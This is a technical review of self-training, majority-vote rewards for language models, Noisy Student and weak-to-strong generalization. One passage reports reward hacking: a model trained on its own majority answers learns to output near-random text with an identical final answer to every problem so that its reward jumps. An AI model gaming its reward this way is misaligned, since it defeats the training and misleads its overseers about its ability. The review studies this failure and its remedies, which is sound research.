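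Zuo and colleagues trained models on a test's questions without the answers, then measured their accuracy on the same questions. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, average accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a broader set. On GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, accuracy fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. None of the other five models in the main comparison gained more than 4.9 points on GPQA.

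The gains in mathematics came from more than the model giving its original majority answers more consistently. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) reports that the original model's majority answers on MATH-500 were only 66.4% correct. The trained model's single answers were more accurate than that, so it must have learned to solve some problems that its original majority got wrong.

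### Questions on which the majority is wrong

Zuo and colleagues attribute part of this success to what they call a "lucky hit". At the start of training on AIME 2024, only 37% of the majority labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that most of them differed from the label even when the label was wrong, so they correctly received no reward.

The 92% figure makes the rewards look better than they are. When the majority answer to a question is wrong, only wrong answers are rewarded, so training on that question alone reinforces the model's mistake.

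Wilson and colleagues found that rewards from other questions can outweigh this effect. Each update combines the rewards from many questions and changes parameters that the model uses for all of them. In the models they examined, a question's own rewards accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions. They estimated that the update from the majority rewards still made correct answers more likely on 82% of those questions.

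This works only if the errors on different questions don't push the model in the same direction. To test this, Wilson and colleagues reversed some of the correct rewards for a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They compared the resulting update with the one from correct rewards on a scale where 1 means the same direction, 0 means an unrelated direction and a negative number means an opposing one. Reversing 20% of the rewards at random gave a value of about 1, while reversing 20% by a rule that selected the longest correct answers and the shortest wrong ones gave 0.29. At about 30%, random reversals still gave about 1, and the rule gave −0.13. The majority's real errors affected the update in a similar way to the random reversals.

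The benefit extended to new problems. Of 134 hard problems that Qwen3-4B-Base had not trained on, its majority answer was wrong on 66. After 20 updates with majority rewards, the majority answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance variation between votes would produce. Few of the majority answers that were originally correct became wrong.

On the full set of 500 problems, majority rewards raised the accuracy of the model's majority answers from 74.7% to 77.2%, but rewards based on true labels still did better, raising it to 84.5%. The runs were short and used a single model from the Qwen family, whose models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness. Wilson and colleagues expect majority rewards to fail where many questions share an error, as with widespread misconceptions.

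### Agreement without accuracy

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that continued training on majority rewards pushes the probability of the model's most probable answer to a question towards 1, so if that answer is wrong, the error becomes permanent. The proof treats each question separately and leaves out any help from training on other questions. Training on other questions can also do harm, because a model can earn the maximum reward by giving the same answer to all of them.

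Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its majority answers to about 17,000 competition problems. At first, the model improved about as fast as it did when trained on the correct answers. Its accuracy on other tests peaked after roughly 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed, just as its reward jumped. It had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem.

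The same method did not collapse when Shafayat and colleagues trained the model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. They suggest that the model soon settled on one answer to each problem, after which all its attempts earned the same reward and it had nothing more to learn from. A large dataset keeps supplying problems on which the model's attempts produce different answers, and giving the same answer to every problem is an easy way to make them agree.

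Later work found similar failures. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), a model trained on majority answers reasoned correctly through a problem but then gave "0" as its final answer, because it was rewarded for agreeing with its other attempts. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which was trained on mathematics, was the only model tested that stayed stable under prolonged training with rewards for matching the majority answer.

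Wang and colleagues ran Zuo and colleagues' method on five models and six tests. By the end of training, accuracy was higher than the original model's in 23 of the 30 combinations and lower in four. Training collapsed in the other three. All four declines were on the two multiple-choice tests, possibly because wrong answers are spread over fewer options. They separately followed a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, as it trained on AIME 2025, where its initial accuracy was 0.8%. Its answers gradually became nearly unanimous, but almost all its labels stayed wrong and its accuracy fell to zero.

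Shafayat and colleagues tested several remedies. A set of problems with true answers, amounting to 1% of the data, was enough to show when to stop training. Training on the easiest third of the problems delayed the collapse, and they could select these without true answers by choosing the problems on which the model's answers agreed most.

Shafayat and colleagues took all the majority labels from the original model and kept them fixed. The model could then no longer earn rewards by changing its answers and labels together, and training stayed stable with about the same gains. Wilson and colleagues found that fixed labels were almost as accurate as labels from the current model, but moved the model much less in the direction that true labels would have. That comparison concerns individual updates, however, whereas Shafayat and colleagues measured accuracy over whole training runs.

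## Noisy Student and errors that survive self-training

Comparing a model's answers to similar inputs can sometimes reveal a mistake that repeated sampling cannot, because the model makes it every time. If a model labels a photograph "dog" and a slightly shifted copy "wolf", at least one of the labels is wrong. Consistency regularisation trains a student to give similar inputs the same answer, so the student can learn the right answer for an input with a wrong pseudo-label from similar inputs with correct ones.

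### How Noisy Student works

In *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, Xie, Hovy and colleagues (2019) used this idea to train the most accurate ImageNet classifier at the time. "Noisy" refers to random disturbances of the student during training, not to wrong labels. The method has four steps.

1. A teacher learns from ImageNet's labelled images.
2. The teacher writes pseudo-labels, usually soft ones, for a large set of unlabelled images. It sees the images undistorted, and all of its parts are switched on.
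3. A student of the same size or larger trains on the labelled and pseudo-labelled images together, with noise.
4. The student becomes the next teacher, and the process repeats.

The noise takes three forms. Data augmentation distorts each image at random. Dropout switches off a random half of the signals entering the network's last layer. Stochastic depth skips whole layers at random, the deepest ones up to a fifth of the time. The student therefore has to reach the teacher's answer from a distorted image and with parts of its network missing.

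Without noise, a student with the teacher's architecture could match the soft labels perfectly by becoming a copy of the teacher, and it would then learn nothing more from the unlabelled images. Augmentation prevents this because the student must give a distorted image the label that the teacher gave the clean one. Xie and colleagues add that a network trained with dropout and stochastic depth behaves like an ensemble when all its parts are active, so the student imitates a model stronger than itself.

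The unlabelled images came from JFT, a Google collection of about 300 million images, some of which belong to no ImageNet class. Xie and colleagues used a small classifier to assign each image a class, and kept up to 130,000 images per class from those with more than 30% confidence. They then duplicated images in the smaller classes, for a total of 130 million images, 81 million of them distinct.

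After five rounds with progressively larger students, the final network scored 87.4% on ImageNet. The same network trained only on the labelled images scored 85.5%, and the previous record was 86.4%. A later version of the paper reports 88.4%. The gain was much larger on ImageNet-A, a set of images chosen because they are hard for standard classifiers, where accuracy rose from 49.6% to 74.2%.

### What the noise contributed

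To measure the effect of the noise, Xie and colleagues used a mid-sized network as both teacher and student for a single round. They removed the noise for the unlabelled images only.

| Model | 1.3 million unlabelled images | 130 million unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 83.3% | 84.0% |
| Student with all the noise | 83.9% | 84.9% |
| Student without augmentation | 83.6% | 84.6% |
| Student without any noise | 83.2% | 84.3% |

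The later version gives 85.1% instead of 84.9%. The student needed noise to beat its teacher with the smaller set of images, but with the larger set it gained 0.3 points without noise, which Xie and colleagues attribute to the randomness of training itself.

The students also learned from ImageNet's true labels, so these results don't show that pseudo-labels alone can make a student more accurate than its teacher. When Xie and colleagues trained their smallest network on pseudo-labels alone, it scored 72.6%, compared with 77.3% for the same network trained on the true labels. They attribute the gap to differences between the JFT images and ImageNet's.

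Larger students did better mostly because they were larger. With a teacher that scored 77.3%, a student of the same size scored 77.9% and a student one size larger scored 79.5%. But the larger network scored 79.2% when trained only on the labelled images.

### The expansion condition

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, prove when consistency can correct a teacher. They call two inputs neighbours if some small alteration of one, such as a crop or a shift, matches an alteration of the other. Let $V$ be a set of inputs, $\mathcal{N}(V)$ the set of all their neighbours, including $V$ itself, and $P_i(V)$ the share of class $i$ that lies in $V$. The class satisfies $(a,c)$-expansion if

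$$P_i(\mathcal{N}(V)) \ge \min\{c\,P_i(V),\,1\} \quad \text{for every } V \text{ with } P_i(V) \le a$$

In words, any set containing at most a fraction $a$ of the class has a neighbourhood that is at least $c$ times its size or covers the whole class.

The proof counts the pseudo-labels that a student contradicts. A perfectly consistent student gives neighbours the same label, so if it copies a set $V$ of the teacher's errors, it must also mislabel all the neighbours of $V$, including those that the teacher labelled correctly. If these correctly labelled neighbours outnumber $V$, the student contradicts more pseudo-labels by copying the errors than by correcting them. A student that fits the pseudo-labels as well as consistency allows will therefore correct the errors.

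The theorem requires the teacher to mislabel less than a third of every class, and sets up to the size of its errors in a class to expand by a factor of more than 3. The classes must also be well separated. Let $\mu$ be a limit on the share of inputs that a small alteration could move into another class. If the student minimises a suitable weighted sum of its disagreement with the teacher and its own inconsistency, then

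$$\text{student's error} \le \frac{2}{c-1}\,(\text{teacher's error}) + \frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu$$

where $c$ is the expansion factor or one over the teacher's highest error rate in any class, whichever is smaller. Wei and colleagues show that when each class is a bell-shaped cloud of points, sets of up to 16% of a class can expand sixfold. If the teacher mislabels 15% of each class and $\mu$ is 0.1%, the student's error is then at most 6.2%. At $c = 3$, the first term equals the teacher's own error, so the formula promises no improvement. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) extends this kind of argument to students stronger than their teachers.

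Real training photographs are rarely similar enough to be neighbours in this sense. The condition applies to all the images that could occur, and Wei and colleagues rely on the network to generalise across the gaps between training images. As a check, they searched all the pictures an image generator could produce for neighbours of misclassified ones. They found correctly classified pictures much closer than any in a sample of 100,000. These examples make expansion plausible for images, but they don't measure $c$ for a real dataset.

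### Scattered errors and a mislabelled cluster

In a hypothetical set of 16 photographs of dogs, 12 were taken by day and 4 at night. The daytime photographs are all neighbours of each other, and so are the night ones. No photographs were taken at dusk, so no night photograph has a daytime neighbour. A teacher labels 12 of the photographs "dog" (D) and 4 "wolf" (W).

| Teacher's errors | Day | Night | Errors a consistent student keeps |
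|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | D D W D D D W D D D W D | D W D D | 0 |
| Clustered | D D D D D D D D D D D D | W W W W | 4 |

When the errors are scattered, a student that labels every daytime photograph a dog contradicts three pseudo-labels, while one that labels them all wolves contradicts nine. For the night photographs, the counts are one and three. The best-fitting student therefore corrects all four errors. Wei and colleagues note that the expansion condition can be restricted to sets of mislabelled inputs. Here, every such set has a neighbourhood at least four times its size.

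When the errors are clustered, the student can be perfectly consistent and still match all 16 pseudo-labels. The night photographs have no neighbours except each other, so their expansion factor is 1. The teacher is 75% accurate in both cases, and only the arrangement of its errors differs.

Photographs taken at dusk could link the two groups, and so could an augmentation that darkens daytime pictures. Wei and colleagues suggest that aggressive augmentation works well in practice because it enlarges neighbourhoods. But augmentation can also make a picture so dark that a dog looks the same as a wolf, and it then links different classes, which raises $\mu$.

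### Confirmation bias

Self-training can make a clustered error harder to remove. Suppose a model wrongly gives each night photograph a 60% chance of showing a wolf. A hard pseudo-label turns this into "wolf", and training on that label pushes the model's estimate towards 100%. Its next pseudo-labels are just as wrong, but the model is more confident in them. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) calls this confirmation bias, meaning that a network overfits to its own incorrect pseudo-labels.

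They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with true labels for only 500 or 4,000 images. After training briefly on these, the network generated soft pseudo-labels for the remaining images and updated them after every pass through the data. The training objective also penalised predictions that spread probability across classes, which pushes soft labels towards a single class.

One of their remedies was mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images and blends the labels in the same proportions. A blend of 70% cat and 30% truck is labelled that way, which discourages extreme confidence. The other remedy was to include at least 16 correctly labelled images in every batch of 100. With only 500 labelled images in the dataset, an ordinary batch contains about one of them.

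| Method | Error with 500 labels | Error with 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pseudo-labelling | 52.4% | 11.4% |
| With 16 labelled images per batch | 35.1% | 10.9% |
| With mixup | 32.1% | 7.2% |
| With both | 13.7% | 6.9% |

With few labels, plain pseudo-labelling may have been worse than ignoring the unlabelled images. A network trained only on labelled images had an error of 43.6% with 500 labels and 19.3% with 4,000. The comparison is rough because that network used extra augmentation and dropout, and because Arazo and colleagues scored it on different images.

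The network grew sharply more certain of its wrong predictions during training, and both remedies reduced that certainty. But the remedies did not work equally well for every network. With 500 labels, a different architecture still had an error of 29.5% with both remedies, and needed dropout and more augmentation to reach 10.9%.

In the dog example, a few correctly labelled night photographs in each batch would directly contradict the teacher's error. Mixup provides no such evidence, but it can keep the network from becoming certain that the night dogs are wolves. This makes the error easier to reverse, though the evidence to correct it has to come from elsewhere. If none of the labelled images shows a dog at night, neither remedy is likely to help much.

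### Keeping only confident pseudo-labels

A common defence against wrong pseudo-labels is to discard those the model has little confidence in. *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) lists three standard versions. FixMatch uses one fixed threshold, FlexMatch a separate threshold for each class, and FreeMatch a threshold that adjusts itself during training.

On average, confident labels are more accurate. In *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification* (2026), a classifier kept only pseudo-labels with at least 95% confidence. Of these, 94.6% were correct when the classifier had true labels for 1% of the images, and 97.7% when it had them for 40%. The rejected labels were much less accurate. Language models show a similar pattern when confidence is measured by agreement among sampled answers. *RESTRAIN* (2025) reports that the majority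 answer's accuracy falls almost linearly as agreement falls.

High accuracy among the accepted labels can hide a systematic error. Suppose a model writes 1,000 pseudo-labels, of which 800 are correct. Of the wrong ones, 150 are scattered and have low confidence. The other 50 are on photos of dogs at night, which the model labels as wolves with 97% confidence. A 95% confidence threshold might keep 650 correct labels and all 50 of these wrong ones. Accuracy rises from 80% to 93%, but all the night photos of dogs are still mislabeled, and these errors now make up 7% of the training labels instead of 5%.

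The filter might also discard photographs taken at dusk, since the model is likely to be unsure about them. Those photographs could have linked the night dogs to correctly labelled ones. Even when the accepted labels are right, they may add little. In the sky-image study, they were mostly for images the classifier already handled well, which the paper describes as a greater limitation than the wrong labels.

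Confident errors are more common when a model is badly calibrated, meaning that its confidence doesn't match its accuracy. *CoVar* (2026) describes how wrong predictions can then pass the threshold as easily as correct ones, and how training reinforces these errors. *When Confidence Fails* (2025) tested filtering on a task in which a model labels every pixel of an image. As the number of labelled images fell, the model became overconfident, and many more false labels passed the threshold. Filtering was therefore least reliable with few true labels, which is when developers most need pseudo-labels.

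Reweighting labels instead of discarding them has a related problem. Iliopoulos and colleagues weight each label by comparing the student's penalty under the teacher's label with its penalty under the true one. If the student already shares the teacher's mistake, its penalty is smaller under the wrong label, so that label would get a weight above 1. They cap the weights at 1 to avoid reinforcing such errors.

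Soft labels are another way to handle images on which the teacher has low confidence. When Xie and colleagues trained on such images, hard pseudo-labels could make the student worse, while soft ones did not. Soft labels preserve the teacher's uncertainty, but they can't add uncertainty to predictions the teacher makes with high confidence.

Other models can help reveal a teacher's errors if they make different mistakes. *Revisiting semi-supervised learning in the era of foundation models* (2025) combines the predictions of several pretrained vision models, after adjusting for differences in their typical confidence. The combined labels were more robust and needed less filtering.

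### Self-training with language models

The same loop can occur in language models. *Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models* (2025) tested self-training on a small model that reads product images and text. The model answered each question seven times, and its consensus answer became a pseudo-label if confidence exceeded 50%. The researchers trained the model on these labels and repeated the process, but accuracy fell. They suspect that the small model's answers were so similar that agreement reflected its biases more than the truth.

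*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of questions with a wrong majority answer rises sharply with difficulty. To reduce these errors, the paper gives answers verified with an outside tool more weight in the vote. The tool adds evidence that the model's own answers do not contain, as the labelled images do in Arazo and colleagues' batches.

Using a language model's confidence in place of agreement doesn't solve the problem. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, the one model that stayed stable with majority rewards collapsed after about 200 updates when its reward was its own confidence. Wilson and colleagues found that rewarding the most common answer gave the wrong reward to 7.5% of responses, compared with 23.3% when they rewarded the answer in which the model was most confident.

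Wilson and colleagues also measured whether errors from majority rewards build up over successive updates. If the errors in different updates are unrelated, their combined size grows roughly with the square root of the number of updates, an exponent of 0.5. If they all push the model in the same direction, the exponent is 1. Over nine updates of one model, the exponent was 0.59, compared with 0.54 when they randomly reversed each error's direction and 0.76 for updates based on true labels. Most of the error cancelled out, but a small part pointed in a common direction and accumulated.

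## Students stronger than their teachers

In most self-training, the student has little knowledge that its teacher lacks. But a student larger than its teacher may have learned much more in pretraining, its initial training on broad data, so the weak teacher's labels may only need to show which task to do. Burns and colleagues tested how well this works with language models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, using about ten million times more pretraining compute for the largest than for the smallest.

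### The weak-to-strong experiment

Burns and colleagues split each language dataset in half. A small model, the weak teacher, learned from the true labels in one half and then labelled the other half. A larger model trained on those weak labels. To find out how well the larger model could do, they also trained a copy of it on true labels, and they called this copy's accuracy the strong ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

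$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}$$

PGR is 0 for a student that is no better than its teacher and 1 for a student that reaches the ceiling. In a test on ImageNet, the teacher was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that scored 56.6%. The students were classifiers built on DINO networks, which had learned from images without any labels. The stronger student scored 64.2% with AlexNet's labels and 74.9% with true ones, so its PGR was 7.6/18.3, or 42%. A weaker student scored 60.7% with AlexNet's labels and 63.7% with true ones, for a PGR of 58%, so a higher PGR doesn't always mean a more accurate student.

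On 22 yes-or-no language tasks, students almost always outperformed their teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, students could recover more than 40% of the gap when they were close in size to their teachers, but they recovered almost none of it with the smallest teachers. When predicting which of two chatbot answers people preferred, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap.

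When the student was much larger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen every training example once. The student was apparently learning patterns in its teacher's errors. Memorised labels cannot explain the fall, because no example had been repeated. If Burns and colleagues had used true labels to choose when to stop training, the PGR on language tasks would have been about 15 percentage points higher than at the end of training.

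### Errors designed to be easy or hard to copy

Burns and colleagues tested how the pattern of errors matters by building teachers that a student could imitate exactly. They used the internal features that a mid-sized language model computed for each question in SciQ, a set of science questions. Each teacher was a linear classifier that used only the first $k$ features. The student was a linear classifier with more of the same features, so it could reproduce its teacher by ignoring the extra ones.

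These students were barely more accurate than their teachers, even though the extra features would have allowed them to do better. They also agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, which is possible only if they copied some of the teachers' errors.

Burns and colleagues then replaced each teacher's labels with the true labels and flipped enough of them at random to keep the same share of wrong labels. Students trained on these labels were much more accurate than the labels.

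A third version combined the two kinds of error. The teacher used 300 features, and Burns and colleagues flipped some of its labels at random. A student with all the features came close to the accuracy the teacher had before the flips. For example, if such a teacher is right 80% of the time and random flips change a fifth of its labels, 68% of the labels are correct. The student would still reach about 80%, because training averages out the flips but keeps the errors the student can predict.

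The same contrast appeared when they fine-tuned whole language models. Starting from true labels, they flipped as many as a real weak teacher would get wrong, but chose which ones to flip in five ways:

- at random;
- on the longest prompts;
- on the shortest prompts;
- on the questions about which the strong ceiling model was least sure;
- on the questions that the strong ceiling model answered correctly with the most confidence.

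The students' results varied widely even though the labels were equally accurate. Students trained by a real weak teacher often improved at first and then learned the teacher's errors. When the errors were on the longest prompts, students learned them much sooner, since length is an easy pattern to detect. When the errors were random, the students' accuracy often improved throughout training.

In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues put the weak label into the question by ending each prompt with "I think this is correct. What do you think?" or the same text with "incorrect", depending on the label. The student could match every label by copying one word. The average PGR under ordinary training was 0.002, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks. The larger models still had what they had learned in pretraining, but the training did not favour using it over copying.

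When Burns and colleagues added random errors to a real weak teacher's labels, the students imitated the teacher less closely, especially early in training, but did not end up more accurate. Random noise can obscure a systematic error for a while, but it adds no information about the correct answer.

### Larger students copied fewer errors

Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with their teachers less often, especially on questions that the teacher got wrong. This happened even though larger students have more capacity to learn their teachers' errors. The trend also appeared in chess and in predicting people's preferences.

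Their explanation is that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited training data. A small model may get a question wrong because of a quirk in its features that the larger model lacks. The larger model's features may fit the true answers more easily than these errors.

Burns and colleagues doubt that this advantage will last. They expect future models to predict human errors well, and they note that their students' pretraining data probably included similar questions with answers written by people. Knowledge that no one has written down might be harder to draw out. The AlexNet experiment partly addresses this concern, because the DINO networks were pretrained without classification labels.

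They also tried to make students copy fewer errors by adding a confidence loss, which rewards a student for being confident in its own answers. On a yes-or-no question, suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability $w$, and let $h$ be the student's current answer, rounded to 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no". The student then trains towards

$$(1-\alpha)\,w + \alpha\,h$$

If the teacher assigns "yes" a probability of 80% and the student favours "no", ordinary training pushes the student towards 80%. With $\alpha = 0.75$, the value for the largest students, the target is only 20%, so training strengthens the student's own answer. The weight $\alpha$ starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training so that the student can first learn the task from the weak labels. The rounding threshold is set so that half the answers in each batch become "yes", which suits datasets with equal numbers of both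 answers.

With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, mostly because the student copied fewer of the teacher's errors. In a few cases, the student agreed with the true labels more often than with the weak labels it had trained on. For smaller students, the method was slightly worse than ordinary training. It also helped little when the prompt contained the weak label. The average PGR there was 0.046, with large variation between tasks. Like self-training, the method can also reinforce an error that the student shares with its teacher.

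### The part of an error that a student inherits

For linear students under squared error, one can calculate exactly how much of a teacher's error the student will copy. Let $f$ be the true answer and $e$ the teacher's error, so the teacher's answer is $f + e$. A student with unlimited data learns the closest approximation to the teacher's answers that its features allow. This is a projection $P$, which keeps the part of the answers that the student can represent. Let $Q$ be the part that it leaves out. The student's answer is $P(f+e)$, and its error is

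$$P(f+e) - f = Pe - Qf$$

The two terms on the right are uncorrelated, so their average squares add. With $\|\cdot\|^2$ for the average square over all inputs, Li and Cai give

$$\text{student's error} = \|Qf\|^2 + \|Pe\|^2, \qquad \text{teacher's error} = \|Pe\|^2 + \|Qe\|^2$$

and therefore

$$\text{gain} = \|Qe\|^2 - \|Qf\|^2$$

The term $\|Qf\|^2$ is the student's minimum error, which it would have even with true labels. The student also reproduces the part of the teacher's error that it can represent, but not the rest. It outperforms its teacher if the part it doesn't reproduce is larger than $\|Qf\|^2$.

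In Li and Cai's example, the floor is 2 and the teachers' average squared error is 5, made up of a large part of 4 and a small part of 1. If the student can represent only the small part, its error is 2 + 1 = 3, which is better than the teachers'. If it can represent only the large part, its error is 2 + 4 = 6, which is worse, even though the teachers are just as accurate as before.

The SciQ teachers correspond to a case in which the student can represent all of the teacher's outputs. In this theory, such a student becomes an exact copy of its teacher, so the gain is zero. The small gains in the experiment could come from limited data and from a mild penalty on large weights, which the calculation leaves out.

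If the floor is zero, the gain also equals the average squared disagreement between the teacher and the trained student. Moses Charikar, Chirag Pabbaraju and Kirankumar Shiragur established this connection in *Quantifying the gain in weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) and called the disagreement "misfit". Misfit would be a convenient estimate of the gain because a developer can measure it without true labels, but the estimate depends on the student being able to represent the true answer exactly.

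### Why unlabelled data cannot settle the question

Li and Cai prove that without such an assumption, no amount of unlabelled data can show whether the student is better than its teacher. In their example, each input consists of three independent numbers, $u$, $z$ and $v$, each equally likely to be 1 or −1. The student can use $u$ and $z$ but not $v$. The teacher answers $2u + z + v$, so the student learns $2u + z$. The true answer is one of two possibilities.

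| True answer | Teacher's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|
| $\tfrac{1}{2}u + v$ | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| $-\tfrac{1}{2}u - v$ | 11.25 | 8.25 |

In the first case, the teacher is right about $v$, and the student loses that information. In the second, the teacher has the sign of $v$ wrong, and the student does better by ignoring $v$. The inputs, the teacher's answers, the student's answers and the misfit of 1 are the same in both cases. Any method that decides without true labels whether the student has improved must therefore be wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases.

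A few true labels can settle it. Write $t$ for the teacher's answer, $s$ for the student's and $y$ for the true label. Expanding the squared errors gives

$$\text{gain} = \mathbb{E}[t^2] - \mathbb{E}[s^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[y\,(t-s)]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over inputs. The first two terms need no labels. Only the last one does, and a developer can estimate it by multiplying each true label by the disagreement on that input and averaging the results. In the example, the disagreement is $v$, and $yv$ is always positive in the first case and always negative in the second. A single correct label is enough to tell them apart.

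With noisy labels, the number of labels needed grows with the noise and with one over the square of the gain, so a small gain takes more labels to detect than a large one. Checking many teachers at once requires more labels only if their disagreements with their students differ from teacher to teacher. In Li and Cai's simulations, about 100 labels were enough to judge either 2 or 256 teachers with identical disagreements. When the disagreements were unrelated, the number rose from 175 for 2 teachers to 749 for 256.

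A developer with several teachers also has to decide how much weight to give each one. If there are $m$ teachers, Li and Cai's method has an expected error, beyond that of the best weights, of at most

$$\frac{(m-1)\,v_0^2}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of true labels and $v_0^2$ is a limit on their expected square. For five teachers, 400 labels and $v_0^2 = 1$, this is 0.01. The number of features in the student does not appear in the formula, because the true labels only have to compare a few finished students and do not have to train one. However, these results concern linear students, and Li and Cai tested them only on synthetic data.

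Weak and true labels can complement each other in language models too. Burns and colleagues used true labels to train a linear classifier on a strong model's internal features, and it averaged 72% accuracy on a group of language tasks. When they first fine-tuned the model on weak labels, the same kind of classifier reached 78%. Fine-tuning the whole model on true labels gave 82%. Training on weak labels evidently made the correct answers easier to read from the model's features.

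### Similar teachers and students

A student can fail to correct a teacher because it would have made the same mistake itself. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar two models are by how often they agree beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

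Two models that are each 90% accurate on yes-or-no questions would agree 82% of the time if their errors were independent. If they agree 91% of the time, $\kappa$ is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues used a version of this measure that takes the models' probabilities into account.

Goel and colleagues trained three students of 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from four teachers of 1 to 3 billion parameters, on 15 of the language tasks and with the confidence loss. Students gained more on tasks where they had been less similar to their teachers before training; the correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85. Much of this reflected differences in accuracy between teacher and student, and the correlation weakened to −0.35 after they controlled for those differences. They note that it does not prove that dissimilarity causes the gain.

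| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Teacher | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the teacher's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on true labels | 86.3% |
| Either the teacher or the student trained on true labels is right | 89.2% |

The teachers were initially more accurate than the students because they had already trained on the task, but each had knowledge the other lacked. When the teacher got a question wrong but a student trained on true labels got it right, the weakly taught student was right 71.9% of the time, so it must have relied on its own knowledge. In the reverse case, the weakly taught student was right 42.2% of the time.

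Goel and colleagues attribute the second figure to knowledge passed from teacher to student, and conclude that the strong ceiling is not a true upper limit. Chance probably contributes too, since two training runs of the same model rarely make exactly the same mistakes. Reaching the 89.2% in the table would also require knowing which of the two models to trust on each question.

Future teachers and students may be less able to correct each other's mistakes. Across 130 language models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they compared only models from different developers. This matters most for errors that a student shares with its teacher from the start, because then neither the teacher's labels nor the student's own knowledge indicates the right answer.

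### Errors tied to a misleading feature

Hunter Lang, David Sontag and Aravindan Vijayaraghavan's theory of weak-to-strong generalization (2024) separates two ways a student classifier can improve on its teacher. In pseudolabel correction, the student gives the right answer where the teacher's label was wrong, and in coverage expansion it gives the right answer where the teacher provided no label. Correction depends on mislabelled inputs having enough correctly labelled neighbours, the same kind of expansion condition as in self-training. As *Trust Functions* (2026) summarises it, students inherit systematic errors unless the structure of the data makes correction possible.

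Misleading features are a common source of such errors. Photographs of cows usually show pasture and photographs of camels usually show desert, so a teacher may rely partly on the background and do badly on a cow in the desert. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) analysed how this affects the student in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* They call examples with an unusual combination of animal and background the minority group, and distinguish its share in the labelled data used to train the teacher from its share in the new data that the teacher labels for the student.

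The theory predicts that the student will outperform its teacher if the two shares are equal and it has enough teacher-labelled examples. If the shares differ, the student may never outperform the teacher, even with unlimited examples. The gain tends to shrink as the square of the difference grows. A developer who gives the student a more balanced set of photographs than the teacher had, perhaps to reduce the bias, could therefore make the gain smaller.

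In this theory, both models can represent the correct rule perfectly. The student is stronger because it separates the animal from the background more cleanly and so needs fewer examples to learn the rule. The failure therefore comes from the mismatch between the data that shaped the teacher's errors and the data on which the student learns from them, rather than from a limit on what the student can represent, which causes the floor in Li and Cai's formula. Liu and colleagues found the predicted pattern in experiments on synthetic data and real classification tasks.

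They also propose a remedy for such failures. After ordinary training on the weak labels, they retrain the student on the examples it is most confident about, using a loss function less sensitive to wrong labels. This doesn't require knowing which examples belong to the minority group. It improved results consistently across ten teacher-student pairs on several image datasets.

Burns and colleagues had less success with similar methods on language tasks. They used the same loss function without selecting examples by the student's confidence, and saw no improvement over ordinary training. Keeping only the labels the *teacher* was most confident in helped when about 60% of the labels were correct, but not when around 70–80% were.

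### How large the gain can be

Theories of weak-to-strong generalization usually rely on one of three advantages: greater capacity, better regularisation or early stopping (*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, 2026). Each keeps the student from fitting its teacher too closely.

A simple limit follows from the fact that a student cannot improve on its teacher without disagreeing with it. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, measure error and disagreement by the mismatch between probability distributions. Let $L_T$ and $L_S$ be the teacher's and student's errors and $D$ the disagreement between them. They prove that

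$$L_T - C\sqrt{D} \;\le\; L_S \;\le\; L_T + C\sqrt{D}$$

for some constant $C$. Training on the teacher's labels reduces $D$, so it also reduces the greatest possible gain. If $D$ falls to a quarter, the limit on the gain halves. The formula also limits how much worse the student can become, but it cannot show which of the two will happen.

*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) calculates how the student's error changes over time. The networks have a first layer of fixed random features, and only the output layer learns. The teacher has a limited number of features and fits the true answers as well as those features allow. The student has unlimited features, so it can represent its teacher's answers fully, including the errors.

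Even so, the student can do better than the teacher if its training stops early enough. It learns simple components of the teacher's answers faster than complex ones, so if the true answer is simple, the student can learn most of it before it picks up the teacher's more complex errors. If training continues indefinitely, the student reproduces the teacher exactly.

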